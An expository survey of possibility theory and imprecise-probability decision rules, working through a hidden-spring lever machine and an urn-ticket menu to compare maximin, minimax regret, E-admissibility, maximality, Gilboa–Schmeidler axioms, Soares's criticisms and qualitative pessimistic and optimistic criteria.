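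Combining possibility measures can also give a result that isn't a possibility measure. *A geometric and game-theoretic study of the conjunction of possibility measures* (Miranda, Troffaes and Destercke, 2014) considers two sources that assign degrees of possibility to the same states. If one gives (0.5, 1) to heads and tails and the other gives (1, 0.5), only a fair coin satisfies both. Taking the smaller degree for each side yields (0.5, 0.5), which isn't a possibility distribution because neither degree is 1. If the sources give (1, 0.3) and (0.5, 1), heads can have a probability of at most 0.5 and tails at most 0.3, so no probability distribution satisfies both.

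Miranda and colleagues still see good reasons to use possibility measures. Experts can supply the degrees easily, readers can see the whole distribution in a graph, and exact calculation takes little computation. These advantages are more likely to outweigh the loss when the agent's knowledge takes the form "probably in here, almost certainly in there" than when it consists of known frequencies.

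### Degrees that only rank

The degrees define a credal set only if their numerical values are meaningful. In the *ordinal* reading, the degrees (1, 0.6, 0.2) mean only that a new spring is more plausible than a worn one and a worn one more plausible than a broken one, so (1, 0.9, 0.1) describes the same state of knowledge. As upper bounds on probability, the two would differ, since the first limits the probability of "worn or broken" to 0.6 and the second allows 0.9. An ordinal possibility distribution therefore has no credal set, and an agent that multiplies its degrees by payoffs is using information the distribution doesn't contain.

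An ordinal agent can still compare events by their most plausible states. Dubois and Prade use this to interpret rules with exceptions. "If A, then generally B" means that the most plausible case of A with B is more plausible than any case of A without B. An agent *accepts* an event that is more possible than its opposite, and if it accepts A and accepts B, it also accepts "A and B". This fails if the agent instead accepts every event with high probability. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, but one must win. The possibilistic agent avoids the contradiction because, if every ticket could equally well win, it doesn't accept of any particular ticket that it will lose.

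Taking the maximum approximates ordinary addition when probabilities differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a worn spring has a probability of one in a thousand and a broken one has a probability of one in a million. The probability of either is 0.001001, which has the same order of magnitude as the larger of the two. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions* represent only these orders of magnitude, as whole numbers, and Dubois and Prade show that they obey the rules of possibility after a change of scale. This justifies using the maximum for events whose probabilities are all far apart, but not for values as close as 0.6 and 0.2.

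### Where the degrees come from

The ordinal reading needs only a ranking from an expert. If the expert sorts the states into k classes from most to least plausible, one can give class j the degree (k + 1 − j)/k, which yields 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for the three springs. Dubois and Prade stress that these numbers are only a convenience, since any others in the same order would do. Reading them as probability bounds would imply that the spring is broken with a probability of at most 1/3, which the expert never claimed.

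Nested statements of confidence do support the numerical reading. Suppose a mechanic is at least 40% sure that the spring is new and at least 80% sure that it isn't broken. If an event A has necessity at least λ, states inside A can have degree up to 1, and states outside it can have degree at most 1 − λ. Taking the smallest limit for each state gives the degrees used above, which are 1 for new, 0.6 for neither new nor broken, and 0.2 for broken. Their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the mechanic's percentages.

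In statistics, a 95% *confidence region* comes from a procedure that captures the true parameter in at least 95% of samples, whatever the parameter's value. Given a nested family of such regions, one for each level, Raner sets the degree of possibility of a parameter value θ to the largest α for which the region at level 1 − α contains θ. If the 95% region contains a value but the 90% region does not, that value's degree is between 0.05 and 0.1.

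Another method takes the *likelihood* of θ, the probability it gives to the data, and divides it by the largest likelihood of any θ. If lever B, with no known spring inside, pays on 6 of 10 pulls, the best-fitting value is 0.6, which gets degree 1. The value 0.5 gets 0.82 and 0.3 gets 0.15. Raner objects that these ratios lack a standard scale, so that 0.15 may be strong evidence against a value in one problem and weak evidence in another. The remedy is to replace the ratio for each θ with the probability that, if θ were true, data would fit it at least as badly as the observed data do. This lowers the degree for 0.5 to 0.75 and the degree for 0.3 to 0.08. With these new degrees, the true value gets a degree below α in at most a fraction α of samples.

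Giving each state the total probability of all states no more probable than itself turns a probability distribution into a possibility distribution whose credal set contains the original. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become degrees of 1, 0.4 and 0.4. When no two states are equally probable, the result is the most informative possibility distribution that still covers the original. *Possibilistic inferential models* recommends this transformation on the ground that nothing justifies more imprecision than it takes to cover the distribution. Dubois and Prade show that dividing each probability by the largest one instead can leave the original outside the credal set. In the example, this would give degrees of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, so the last two states together would have possibility 1/3, although their probability is 0.4.

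Raner also gives a reason to prefer degrees to probabilities. By the *false confidence theorem*, any ordinary probability distribution computed from data will, under mild conditions, often give high probability to some false claim. In the lever example, an agent with an even prior over θ gives more than 99% probability to the claim "θ lies outside the interval from 0.599 to 0.601" whatever ten pulls show, even if θ is exactly 0.6. With calibrated degrees, a false claim rarely gets high necessity, and this one gets zero necessity after 6 payments in 10 pulls. A Bayesian can fairly reply that 99% is the right degree of belief, because the interval is tiny and ten pulls are few. The theorem is a strong argument only for someone who wants error rates to hold for every claim and every true value.

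### Possibility for the parameter, probability for chance

A possibility measure on "pays" and "fails" can't say that lever A pays half the time. (Possibility degrees for hypotheses about the lever don't have this problem, because each hypothesis can carry an exact probability.) The statistician Jeremie Houssineau developed *outer probability measures* in 2018 to combine the two. In the form that Thomas and Houssineau (2024), in *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty*, use, a possibility function f grades the values of a fixed unknown parameter θ, and each θ gives the outcomes a probability distribution P_θ. The *credibility* that θ is in A and the outcome is in B is

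P̄(A × B) = the largest value of f(θ)·P_θ(B) for θ in A.

For the spring, f is (1, 0.6, 0.2). The credibility that the next pull pays is the largest of 1 × 0.8, 0.6 × 0.5 and 0.2 × 0, which is 0.8. The credibility that it fails is the largest of 1 × 0.2, 0.6 × 0.5 and 0.2 × 1, which is 0.3. The two add up to 1.1, but they would add up to 1 if the agent knew the spring. Thomas and Houssineau use the excess, here 0.1, to measure how much the agent's ignorance matters for the outcome. Under total ignorance about the spring, the credibilities are 0.8 and 1, so the excess is 0.8.

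Such a measure is useful when an agent chooses what to learn next. More data reduces ignorance but not chance, so the agent should pull the levers it knows least about. Thomas and Houssineau argue that the distinction is hard to maintain when probability represents both, and that the usual entropy-based measures violate conditions one would expect a measure of ignorance to meet. A Bayesian can keep a separate distribution over θ, but a forecast that averages over it no longer shows which lever the agent understands.

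The earlier objection to treating a car's fixed but unknown mass as random also applies to the spring. Ni and colleagues add that a probability distribution has to allocate all of its probability mass, which presumes knowledge an ignorant agent doesn't have. Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory*, report that separating these two kinds of uncertainty keeps many conveniences of Bayesian inference, including a form of Bayes' rule for learning from data.

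The outer measure is less closely connected to credal sets. On the earlier reading, f stands for a quadrilateral of distributions over the spring, and under one of them, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the lever fails with probability 0.48. The outer measure gives failure a credibility of only 0.3, because it multiplies the probability of failure under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's degree of possibility and takes the largest product. As a selling price, 0.3 is also incoherent. If a ticket pays 1 when the lever fails, adding a sure payment of 1 should raise its price by exactly 1, to 1.3, but the formula gives the largest of 1 × 1.2, 0.6 × 1.5 and 0.2 × 2, which is 1.2.

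In *What should we update?*, Houssineau (2026) acknowledges that outer measures are not coherent after updating. He proposes to update first, then keep every θ whose degree exceeds a threshold and take the worst case among them, without discounting any of them. With a threshold of 0.3, the new and worn springs remain, and the chance of failure lies between 0.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the broken spring also remains, and the chance of failure may be as high as 1. This gives an ordinary set of distributions again, but the agent has to choose the threshold.

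## Choosing an action from a set of distributions

A credal set gives each action a range of expected values, and when the ranges overlap the agent needs a further rule to choose. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from an urn. The ball is red with probability p and black otherwise, and the agent knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. It can take one of five tickets (the letter E already stands for expected values):

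| Ticket | Pays on red | Pays on black | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 2 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 | 1 | 7 |

The payoffs are in units of utility, so they already include the agent's attitude to risk. If the agent knew p, it would take the ticket with the highest expected payoff.

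C pays more than D whatever the colour, and every rule below rejects D. F is also a poor choice when A is available, because A always pays 1 more. A and C are harder to compare, because A is worth more than C if p is above 0.4 and less if p is below 0.4. *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* compares three decision rules on a very similar menu, which has a sure payoff of 0.4 and two opposite bets that pay 1.

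### Rules that score each option

The *maximin rule* chooses the option f with the highest lower expectation L(f), which here is C. It is often called Γ-maximin to distinguish it from an older rule that compares only the lowest payoffs. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) points out that the two rules agree when the credal set contains every distribution.

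The *maximax rule* chooses the option with the highest upper expectation U(f), which is A or B. The rule is useful in learning, though it looks reckless for a single draw. Badings and colleagues describe "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a common way to explore in reinforcement learning, as planning for the most favourable model in the set. The UCB algorithm for bandits is optimistic in the same way. Kosoy explains that this helps because if the optimistic estimate of an arm is right, the agent is already doing as well as it can. If it's wrong, the agent gets data that shrink the arm's interval, which can happen only a limited number of times.

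*Hurwicz's rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, chooses the option with the highest

αU(f) + (1 − α)L(f),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 on the best case. A scores 8α + 2(1 − α) = 2 + 6α and C always scores 4, so the agent prefers A to C once α exceeds 1/3. It isn't clear where α should come from, and an observer may be unable to tell it apart from the width of the set. With two outcomes and α no greater than 1/2, a Hurwicz agent makes exactly the same choices as a maximin agent with a narrower interval. If α is 1/4, for example, A scores 3.5, which is also its maximin score when p ranges from 0.35 to 0.65.

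*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, looks at what the agent might miss. Under a given distribution, the regret of f is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option on the menu. The rule chooses the f with the smallest value of

max over p in M of [max over g of E_p[g] − E_p[f]].

If p is 0.2, B is worth 8 and A only 2, so A's regret is 6. B's largest regret is also 6, by symmetry. C's largest regret is 4, at either end of the interval, while D and F can each have a regret of 7, so the rule picks C.

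### Rules that discard options

Other rules discard the options that fail some test and permit all the rest.

Levi's *E-admissibility*, the rule for which convexity made a difference, permits an option f if at least one p in M gives E_p[f] ≥ E_p[g] for every option g on the menu. A has the highest expected value when p is at least 1/2, and B does when p is at most 1/2. For every p, one of them has an expected value of at least 5, so C is never E-admissible, although it is the maximin choice.

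Peter Walley's *maximality* compares options two at a time. It discards f if some option g has L(g − f) > 0, meaning the agent would pay to swap f for g. A − F is always 1, so the rule discards F. It keeps C, because swapping C for A has an expected loss of 2 if p is 0.2, and swapping C for B has the same expected loss if p is 0.8.

*Interval dominance* discards f only if some g has L(g) > U(f). C, which is always worth 4, eliminates D but not F, which may be worth as much as 7. A doesn't eliminate F either, because the test compares A's value at p = 0.2 with F's value at p = 0.8, even though p can't take both values at once.

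| Rule | Tickets it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximin | C |
| Maximax | A, B |
| Hurwicz | C if α < 1/3; A, B if α > 1/3 |
| Minimax regret | C |
| E-admissibility | A, B |
| Maximality | A, B, C |
| Interval dominance | A, B, C, F |

Troffaes removes options like F, which pays less than A on either colour, before applying any rule, but the weakness of interval dominance remains in his own example. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. One option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails, so neither is better for both outcomes. The first has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set, by at least 0.02, but interval dominance still permits both.

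Some of the overlaps in the table hold for every menu. Troffaes proves that maximax choices are E-admissible, that E-admissible choices and maximin choices are maximal, and that maximal options survive interval dominance. A maximin choice f must be maximal because if L(g − f) > 0 for some option g, then L(g) ≥ L(f) + L(g − f) > L(f), so f doesn't have the highest lower expectation. Interval dominance never discards a maximal option, so it can serve as a quick first filter. With 100 options, it needs 200 lower and upper expectations, whereas maximality needs 9,900.

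On the lever machine, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit exactly the same levers if each lever has its own credal set and nothing connects them. One lever's worst case can then occur together with another's best case, so L(g − f) equals L(g) − U(f). With lever A at 0.5 and lever B between 0.3 and 0.8, for example, all three rules permit both levers. The five tickets, by contrast, all depend on the same ball, so a single p fixes all of their expected values.

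### Tossing a coin between A and B

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and takes A on heads and B on tails. Its expected payoff is ½·10p + ½·10(1 − p) = 5, whatever p is. A and B each have a lower expectation of 2, but the coin toss has a lower expectation of 5, which is more than the 4 that C guarantees. A maximin agent that can randomise therefore doesn't choose C. A Bayesian never gains by randomising in this way, because under a single distribution the expected payoff of a mixture can't exceed that of its best component.

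The coin toss also stops C from being maximal, because the toss is worth 1 more than C under every p. In general, maximality and E-admissibility coincide once the agent can choose any mixture of its options. Troffaes counts this in favour of E-admissibility. In his coin example the maximin rule picks a sure 2.35, but an agent that randomises between two of the other options, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, can expect 2.4 under every distribution, so he doubts that the sure amount was ever optimal. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues add that if the set of distributions isn't closed, comparing options in pairs, unlike E-admissibility, may fail to identify the options that are best under some distribution, even when all mixtures are available.

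The guarantee of 5 holds only if p does not depend on how the coin lands. If an opponent sets p after seeing the toss, it will choose 0.2 against A or 0.8 against B, and the agent can expect only 2. Even if p does not depend on the toss, an agent that reconsiders afterwards holds a ticket whose lower expectation is 2 and would rather have C. This is one of several difficulties that arise when choices are made in sequence.

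### Adding a ticket that nobody takes

Minimax regret picks C from the full menu, but it picks A when only A and C are available. With only those two, A's largest regret is 2, at p = 0.2, where A is worth 2 and C is worth 4. C's largest regret is 4, at p = 0.8. Adding B raises A's largest regret to 6 and leaves C's at 4, so the rule switches from A to C even though the agent doesn't take ticket B.

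The same thing happens if one works out the regret for each colour first and then takes the expectation. On the short menu, the largest expected regrets are 3.2 for A and 4.8 for C, and adding B raises them to 8 and 6.

A common consistency condition requires that an agent willing to pick C from a large menu also be willing to pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. Someone who controls the menu can add decoys to steer an agent that violates this condition. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) argues that such violations can be legitimate. In Nehring's view, rational choice under this kind of uncertainty aims at robustness, which depends on the context, and aversion to ambiguity is only a "semi-rational" response that results from insisting on consistency. Adding ticket B does mean that, if the urn is mostly black, an agent that takes A passes up 8 instead of 4. But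 that matters only to an agent that cares about missed opportunities as well as what it receives, and the utilities in the table were supposed to include everything it cares about.

Maximin, maximax and Hurwicz's rule score each option separately, so a new ticket can displace the old choice only by scoring higher. E-admissibility also satisfies the consistency condition, but it depends on the menu in another way. C is E-admissible when the only alternative is A, because it is best for p below 0.4, and also when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't determine which options are E-admissible, whereas maximality uses only such comparisons. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* collects properties of this kind to distinguish the rules.

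### The axioms behind maximin

Instead of assuming a credal set, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from an agent's preferences and ask when it will behave like a maximin agent. The objects of preference are *acts*, which assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. A *constant* act assigns the same lottery to every state. To mix two acts half and half is to assign to each state a fair coin toss between what the two acts yield there. The journal version, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, has five main axioms:

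1. *Weak order.* The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. *Certainty independence.* The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act h to the same mixture of g with h.
3. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. *Monotonicity.* If f is at least as good as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
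5. *Uncertainty aversion.* If the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as f.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions, the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. A sixth axiom, that the agent strictly prefers some act to another, makes the set unique.

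The uncertainty aversion axiom requires that an agent who values two actions equally value a coin toss between them at least as highly. A maximin agent satisfies the axiom, and it values A and B at 2 each and the coin toss between them at 5. A Hurwicz agent with α = 0.6 violates it, since it values A and B at 5.6 each and the coin toss at only 5.

Certainty independence weakens the standard *independence* axiom of expected utility theory, which allows h to be any act. The maximin rule violates the standard axiom. It ranks C above A, but when each is mixed half and half with B, the mixture with A is worth 5 and the one with C only 3. B is a hedge for A, because it pays exactly when A doesn't, but it adds risk to C. Gilboa and Schmeidler report the objection that the standard axiom ignores hedging. A constant act can't hedge anything, so they keep the axiom for that case. Mixing A and C each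 half and half with a sure 4 gives 3 and 4, so C stays ahead. They also think people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

The proof derives the conditions for coherent prices from the agent's preferences. Preferences between constant acts determine a utility function, and every other act gets the utility of a constant act that the agent finds equally good. Monotonicity then implies the condition on certain returns, certainty independence implies the condition on scaling, and uncertainty aversion implies the condition on bundles. The utilities of the acts are therefore their lower expectations under some credal set.

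Bayesians can accept all five axioms, since maximising expected utility is the special case in which the set contains one distribution. They reject the rule for larger sets because they insist on independence for every h. Those who favour E-admissibility or maximality reject the weak order axiom because they don't think the agent must be able to compare A with C. Minimax regret also violates that axiom, because the agent's preference between A and C changes with the menu. Anyone who finds the worst case too pessimistic but wants a complete ranking that allows for hedging has to reconsider certainty independence.

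This axiom is demanding because it implies that an agent is exactly as cautious about small stakes as about large ones, even when both are in units of utility. The *variational* model of Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini drops this requirement. It ranks f by the lowest value of E_p[f] + c(p), where the term c(p) is larger for less plausible distributions, so that they have less influence on the ranking. If c(p) = 50(p − ½)², A's lowest value is 4.5, at p = 0.4, and the agent prefers A to C, which is worth 4. If all the payoffs triple, A is worth 10.5 and C is worth 12, so the agent prefers C.

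The *smooth* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji averages over the distributions instead of taking a minimum. The agent gives each p a weight μ(p) and ranks f by the sum of μ(p)·φ(E_p[f]), where φ is a concave function that gives low expected values more influence. Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 each to p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. A is then as good as a sure 4.5 if φ is the square root, 4 if φ is the logarithm, and 3.2 if φ(x) = −1/x. The more concave φ is, the closer the value of A gets to the maximin value of 2. The model doesn't judge an action only by its worst case, but it requires a distribution over distributions, and the agent may have no grounds for choosing one.

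### Only the worst distribution counts

Suppose ticket A paid 19 on red. Its expected value would range from 3.8 to 15.2, and a maximin agent would still choose C's sure 4. A defender of maximin can reply that the credal set doesn't rank the values of p by likelihood, so an agent with some reason to think p is unlikely to be near 0.2 should use a smaller set or a description with degrees. This is a good answer where the limits of the set are firm, as with the blood test that can't tell group A from group B. It is less convincing where the agent has set a sharp limit even though the evidence weakens gradually.

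In *Knightian uncertainty*, one of a series of blog posts against the maximin rule, Nate Soares (2014) argues that the rule doesn't even make an agent cautious. In his "Game of Drawers", the agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which. It can open drawer B, which wins either $2 or $10, or drawer A, which loses $1,000 with a probability of 99%. In the worse box, the prize in the remaining 1% of cases is large enough to give A the higher expected value. If B pays $2 there, any prize above $99,200 is enough. A maximin agent assumes it has the worse box but, like a Bayesian, maximizes expected value within that box, so it opens drawer A and will almost certainly lose $1,000.

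According to Soares, an agent's utilities should account for its caution. He would turn down a gamble that pays $101 on 999 faces of a thousand-sided die and costs $898 on the last, for a safer one with slightly less expected money, because losing $898 would hurt too much. If the same numbers were in units of utility, he would take the gamble. Utilities can also explain some behaviour that looks like maximin. Suppose the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A maximin agent refuses to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1.10 on heads, since the worst case is an expected loss of 6 cents. It also refuses an equivalent ticket on tails, but it accepts the two together for a sure gain of 10 cents. Soares would do the same in a version where losing a single bet hurts enough, because he dislikes large losses.

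The Game of Drawers refutes the idea that maximin prevents disasters. A maximin agent that wants to avoid losing $1,000 also has to build that aversion into its utilities. But utilities can't fully replace a credal set. All the bets on Ellsberg's urns have the same two prizes, so changing the utility of $100 can't explain the usual choices.

### Very wide sets

If p can be anything from 0 to 1, A's lower expectation is 0, and a maximin agent would prefer D's sure 1 even if A paid a million on red. In a sharper example from Soares, the agent knows that one of two tennis players is much better than the other, but has no idea which. The two have already played a match. Since the result is settled, the agent decides that the probability that Anabel won is either 0 or 1, and it has Knightian uncertainty about which. A bookmaker offers the agent odds of a billion to one on whichever player it chooses.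 Either bet is certain to lose under one of the two distributions, so the maximin agent refuses both.

If the agent tosses a coin to decide which player to back, it has an even chance of winning whoever won the match. Its expected gain is then about half a billion times its stake under both distributions, so a maximin agent that can randomise should accept. This works only because the bookmaker offers bets on both players. If the only available bet is on Anabel, the agent can't hedge and still refuses.

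Total ignorance of this kind should be rare. Nobody has to use a set that runs from 0 to 1 just because the match is over, or because a coin has already landed under a cup. Cases are harder when people can list the bad outcomes of a policy but have little idea how likely each one is. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes this as a real problem for regulators and acknowledges that maximin is tempting there, but warns that the rule has serious problems.

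### Who chose the set

A maximin agent choosing between A and C takes C if the lowest p in its set is 0.39 and A if it is 0.41. Evidence rarely determines that lower limit so precisely, so the choice of set can be as arbitrary as a Bayesian's choice of prior and can affect the decision as much.

A mistake about the set has different consequences, though. As long as the true p is in the set, the maximin agent's expected payoff is at least what it calculated. A Bayesian who puts p at 1/2 expects 5 from A but will average only 2 if p is 0.2. The drawback of the maximin agent's guarantee is that it takes 4 from C even when p is 0.8 and A would have averaged 8. Soares imagines showing a maximin agent all the money he has won at the same games, but whether he would have won more than the agent depends on the urns. Choosing A over C gains him an average of 1 per draw if p is 1/2 but costs him 2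 if p is 0.2.

Soares also objects to dividing uncertainty into two kinds. The agent uses probabilities for one kind and assumes the worst about the other, and he sees no reason to treat them differently when both are just limits to the agent's knowledge. The lever machine gives a reasonable basis for the division, since the agent knows the odds for only one lever. In less clear cases, where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. Soares also complains that a maximin agent must stay defensive "forever", however favourable its environment turns out to be. This applies only if the set of distributions never changes, and an agent that learns can drop distributions that no longer fit its observations.

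He does accept maximin as a rule of thumb for people, who tend to be overconfident and to value extra money less the more they have. He would also assume the worst against a real adversary, because a Bayesian who knows about the adversary already expects the worst.

### More than one permitted choice

Maximality doesn't require a complete ranking, but it leaves the agent with A, B and C and no rule for choosing among them. Incomparability is different from a tie. If C and F were equally good, A would be better than C, because A is always worth 1 more than F. But under maximality, C is comparable with neither A nor F.

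Critics worry that maximality permits too much. Someone deciding whether to have children will find serious considerations on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, and if their credal set is large enough, either choice is maximal. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* takes up a similar problem in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good. The indirect effects of helping one cause instead of another may be overwhelmingly important, but they are inscrutable. Mogensen argues that many of the rankings effective altruists have proposed are in tension with maximality, and concludes that no compelling decision theory both takes the long-term future into account and adequately reflects how uncertain it is.

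Defenders of incomplete rules accept this consequence. They argue that if the evidence doesn't show whether one option is better than, worse than or as good as another, it doesn't support any answer a rule produces. This argument is strongest when the agent can gather more evidence. Troffaes notes that as the credal set gets smaller, the three discarding rules can remove more options but never bring one back. If the agent learns that p is at least 0.6, only A remains maximal. Maximin doesn't have this property, since the same information makes it switch from C to A.

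The agent can also reduce the number of permitted choices by considering several decisions together. If it can choose two tickets on the same ball, it can take A and B, which together pay 10 for sure. Two copies of C pay only 8, so that pair is not maximal, although neither A nor B beats C when the agent chooses a single ticket.

When the agent must make a single choice immediately, it can apply a second rule to the options that the first rule permits. Levi's second rule is maximin, applied only to the E-admissible options. On the urn menu, tickets A and B tie under maximin, so his agent may take either of them but not C, which maximin alone would have chosen.

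## Choosing an action from a possibility measure

All the rules for choosing among the urn tickets require a credal set. An agent whose degrees of possibility only rank the states has no credal set, so it needs a rule that compares degrees without adding or multiplying them.

Suppose the machine with the hidden spring has two settings, x and y. The agent rates each outcome on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

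| | New | Worn | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of possibility π | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Utility of x | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Utility of y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Setting x is never worse than y, and it is better if the spring is new, which is the most plausible state.

### A cautious and an adventurous criterion

Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, developed a counterpart to expected utility for such cases. It comes in a pessimistic and an optimistic version. If u(s) is the utility of an act's outcome in state s, the scores are

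pessimistic: the minimum over states of max(1 − π(s), u(s)),

optimistic: the maximum over states of min(π(s), u(s)).

An act has a high pessimistic score if its outcome is acceptable in every plausible state. For x, the three states contribute 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, so the score is 0.5. A broken spring gives the worst outcome, but that state is so implausible that it contributes 0.8. An act has a high optimistic score if its outcome is good in at least one plausible state. For x, the contributions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is 0.9, while y scores 0.5.

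*Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2018) traces the pessimistic criterion to Whalen and the optimistic one to Yager. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez, 2012) notes that people generally prefer the pessimistic version, since they are more often cautious than adventurous. It also defines the pessimistic score in terms of necessity, as the highest level h for which the agent is certain, to degree at least h, of getting a utility of at least h.

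*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 2013) illustrates this with a driver who will be slightly late for a meeting if the road is clear and very late if there is a traffic jam. Suppose these outcomes have utilities 0.8 and 0.2. The pessimistic score of taking the road is the median of 0.8, 0.2 and the necessity of a clear road. If that necessity is 0.9, the score is 0.8, as if the road were certain to be clear. If it is 0.1, the score is 0.2, as if a jam were certain. If it is between 0.2 and 0.8, the score equals the necessity itself.

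### One scale for plausibility and utility

Both formulas compare a degree of possibility with a utility, so both must be on the same scale. An expert who separately ranks the springs by plausibility and the outcomes by desirability hasn't said whether "a worn spring is fairly implausible" is higher or lower on that scale than "this outcome is fairly good".

*Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) shows that the choice between two acts can depend on how utilities are scaled relative to degrees of possibility. Suppose two states have degrees of possibility 1 and 0.5, and there are four possible outcomes. Act f gives the best outcome in the more plausible state and the worst in the other. Act g gives the second-best and the third-best, respectively. If the outcomes have utilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the pessimistic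 scores are 0.4 for f and 0.3 for g. If the utilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the scores are 0.6 for f and 0.7 for g. The outcomes and the states are ranked the same way in both cases. The choice reverses because the utilities are all below 0.5, the minimum score for the less plausible state, in the first case and all above it in the second.

Dubois, Marichal and colleagues (2000), in *The use of the discrete Sugeno integral in decision-making*, reply that the common scale seems artificial but follows from the agent's ability to rank all acts. Consider a bet that gives the worst outcome if the spring is broken and the best outcome otherwise. The bet's pessimistic score is the necessity of "not broken", which is 0.8. If the agent finds a sure outcome exactly as good as this bet, that outcome is also worth 0.8 on the common scale. Such comparisons are also a practical way to obtain the numbers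 from an expert. The reply works for an agent that can rank every sure outcome against every bet, but an expert who supplies two separate rankings may not be able to do this.

Fargier and Perny study rules that need no common scale. Under a *lifting rule*, f is at least as good as g if the event "f does at least as well as g" is at least as plausible as the event "g does at least as well as f". In their example, f ranks above g under both sets of utilities because it does better in the more plausible state. The rule also ranks x above y. But it doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another. It would rank a setting that yields 0.51 with a new spring and 0 otherwise above a sure 0.5, even if a worn spring were almost as plausible as a new one.

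If probability measures how plausible it is that one act does better than another, preferences can form a cycle, as in majority voting. Take three equally probable states and outcomes ranked from 1 (best) to 3. The act (1, 2, 3) beats (2, 3, 1) in two states out of three, (2, 3, 1) beats (3, 1, 2), and (3, 1, 2) beats (1, 2, 3). With possibility degrees, all three acts tie. *Qualitative decision theory* concludes that rules of this kind are sometimes indecisive and sometimes overconfident. Fargier and Perny prove that, under mild conditions, every rule based only on which act does better in each state is a lifting rule, so giving up the common scale has serious drawbacks.

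### The axioms behind the criteria

As with maximin, one can start from preferences and ask when they follow the pessimistic criterion. Dubois, Marichal and colleagues give these conditions for finitely many states and outcomes:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. It isn't indifferent between all acts.
3. If an act gives the same outcome throughout some event, replacing that outcome with a better one never makes the act worse.
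4. If f is better than g and better than a sure outcome r, it is still better than g after every outcome of g below r rises to r.
5. *Pessimism.* If switching from f to g only in the states of some event is an improvement, switching from f to g only in the remaining states is not.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions, there exist a common scale, a utility function and a possibility distribution for which the agent ranks acts by their pessimistic scores. The optimistic criterion has similar axioms, with optimism in place of pessimism. *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013) unifies the two criteria by giving each outcome a pair of numbers that describes it as a small gamble between the best and the worst prize.

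Conditions 4 and 5 are the ones a Bayesian will reject. Suppose a fair coin pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. A Bayesian values this gamble at 5, and so prefers a sure 5.5 to both the gamble and a sure 5. But if the payment on tails rises to 5, the gamble is worth 7.5 and the Bayesian prefers it to the sure 5.5, contrary to condition 4. A Bayesian also prefers a ticket on heads to nothing and a ticket on tails to nothing, whereas a pessimistic agent can value at most one of the tickets above nothing, since an event and its opposite can't both have positive necessity.

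Dubois, Marichal and colleagues defend conditions of this kind for decisions an agent makes only once. Someone who wins or loses 100 euros on a single toss never receives the average, so in their view it would be odd, under ignorance, to value the game at anything other than its best or worst outcome. However, the coin in their example is fair, so the player knows the odds, and most people would pay more for a single ticket with a 99% chance of winning than for one with a 50% chance. The argument is also of limited help to a learning agent, which makes many decisions and collects a reward after each.

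### The drowning effect

Settings x and y both have a pessimistic score of 0.5:

| | New | Worn | Broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: max(1 − π, u) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| y: max(1 − π, u) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The mediocre outcome with a worn spring determines the score, so the advantage of x with a new spring has no effect, which is known as the *drowning effect*. The utility of x with a new spring could be anything from 0.5 to 1 without changing its score, even though a new spring is the most plausible state. The optimistic criterion separates these two settings but has the same problem in other comparisons. It scores x at 0.9 and would give the same score to a setting that yields 0.9 with a new spring and 0.1 otherwise.

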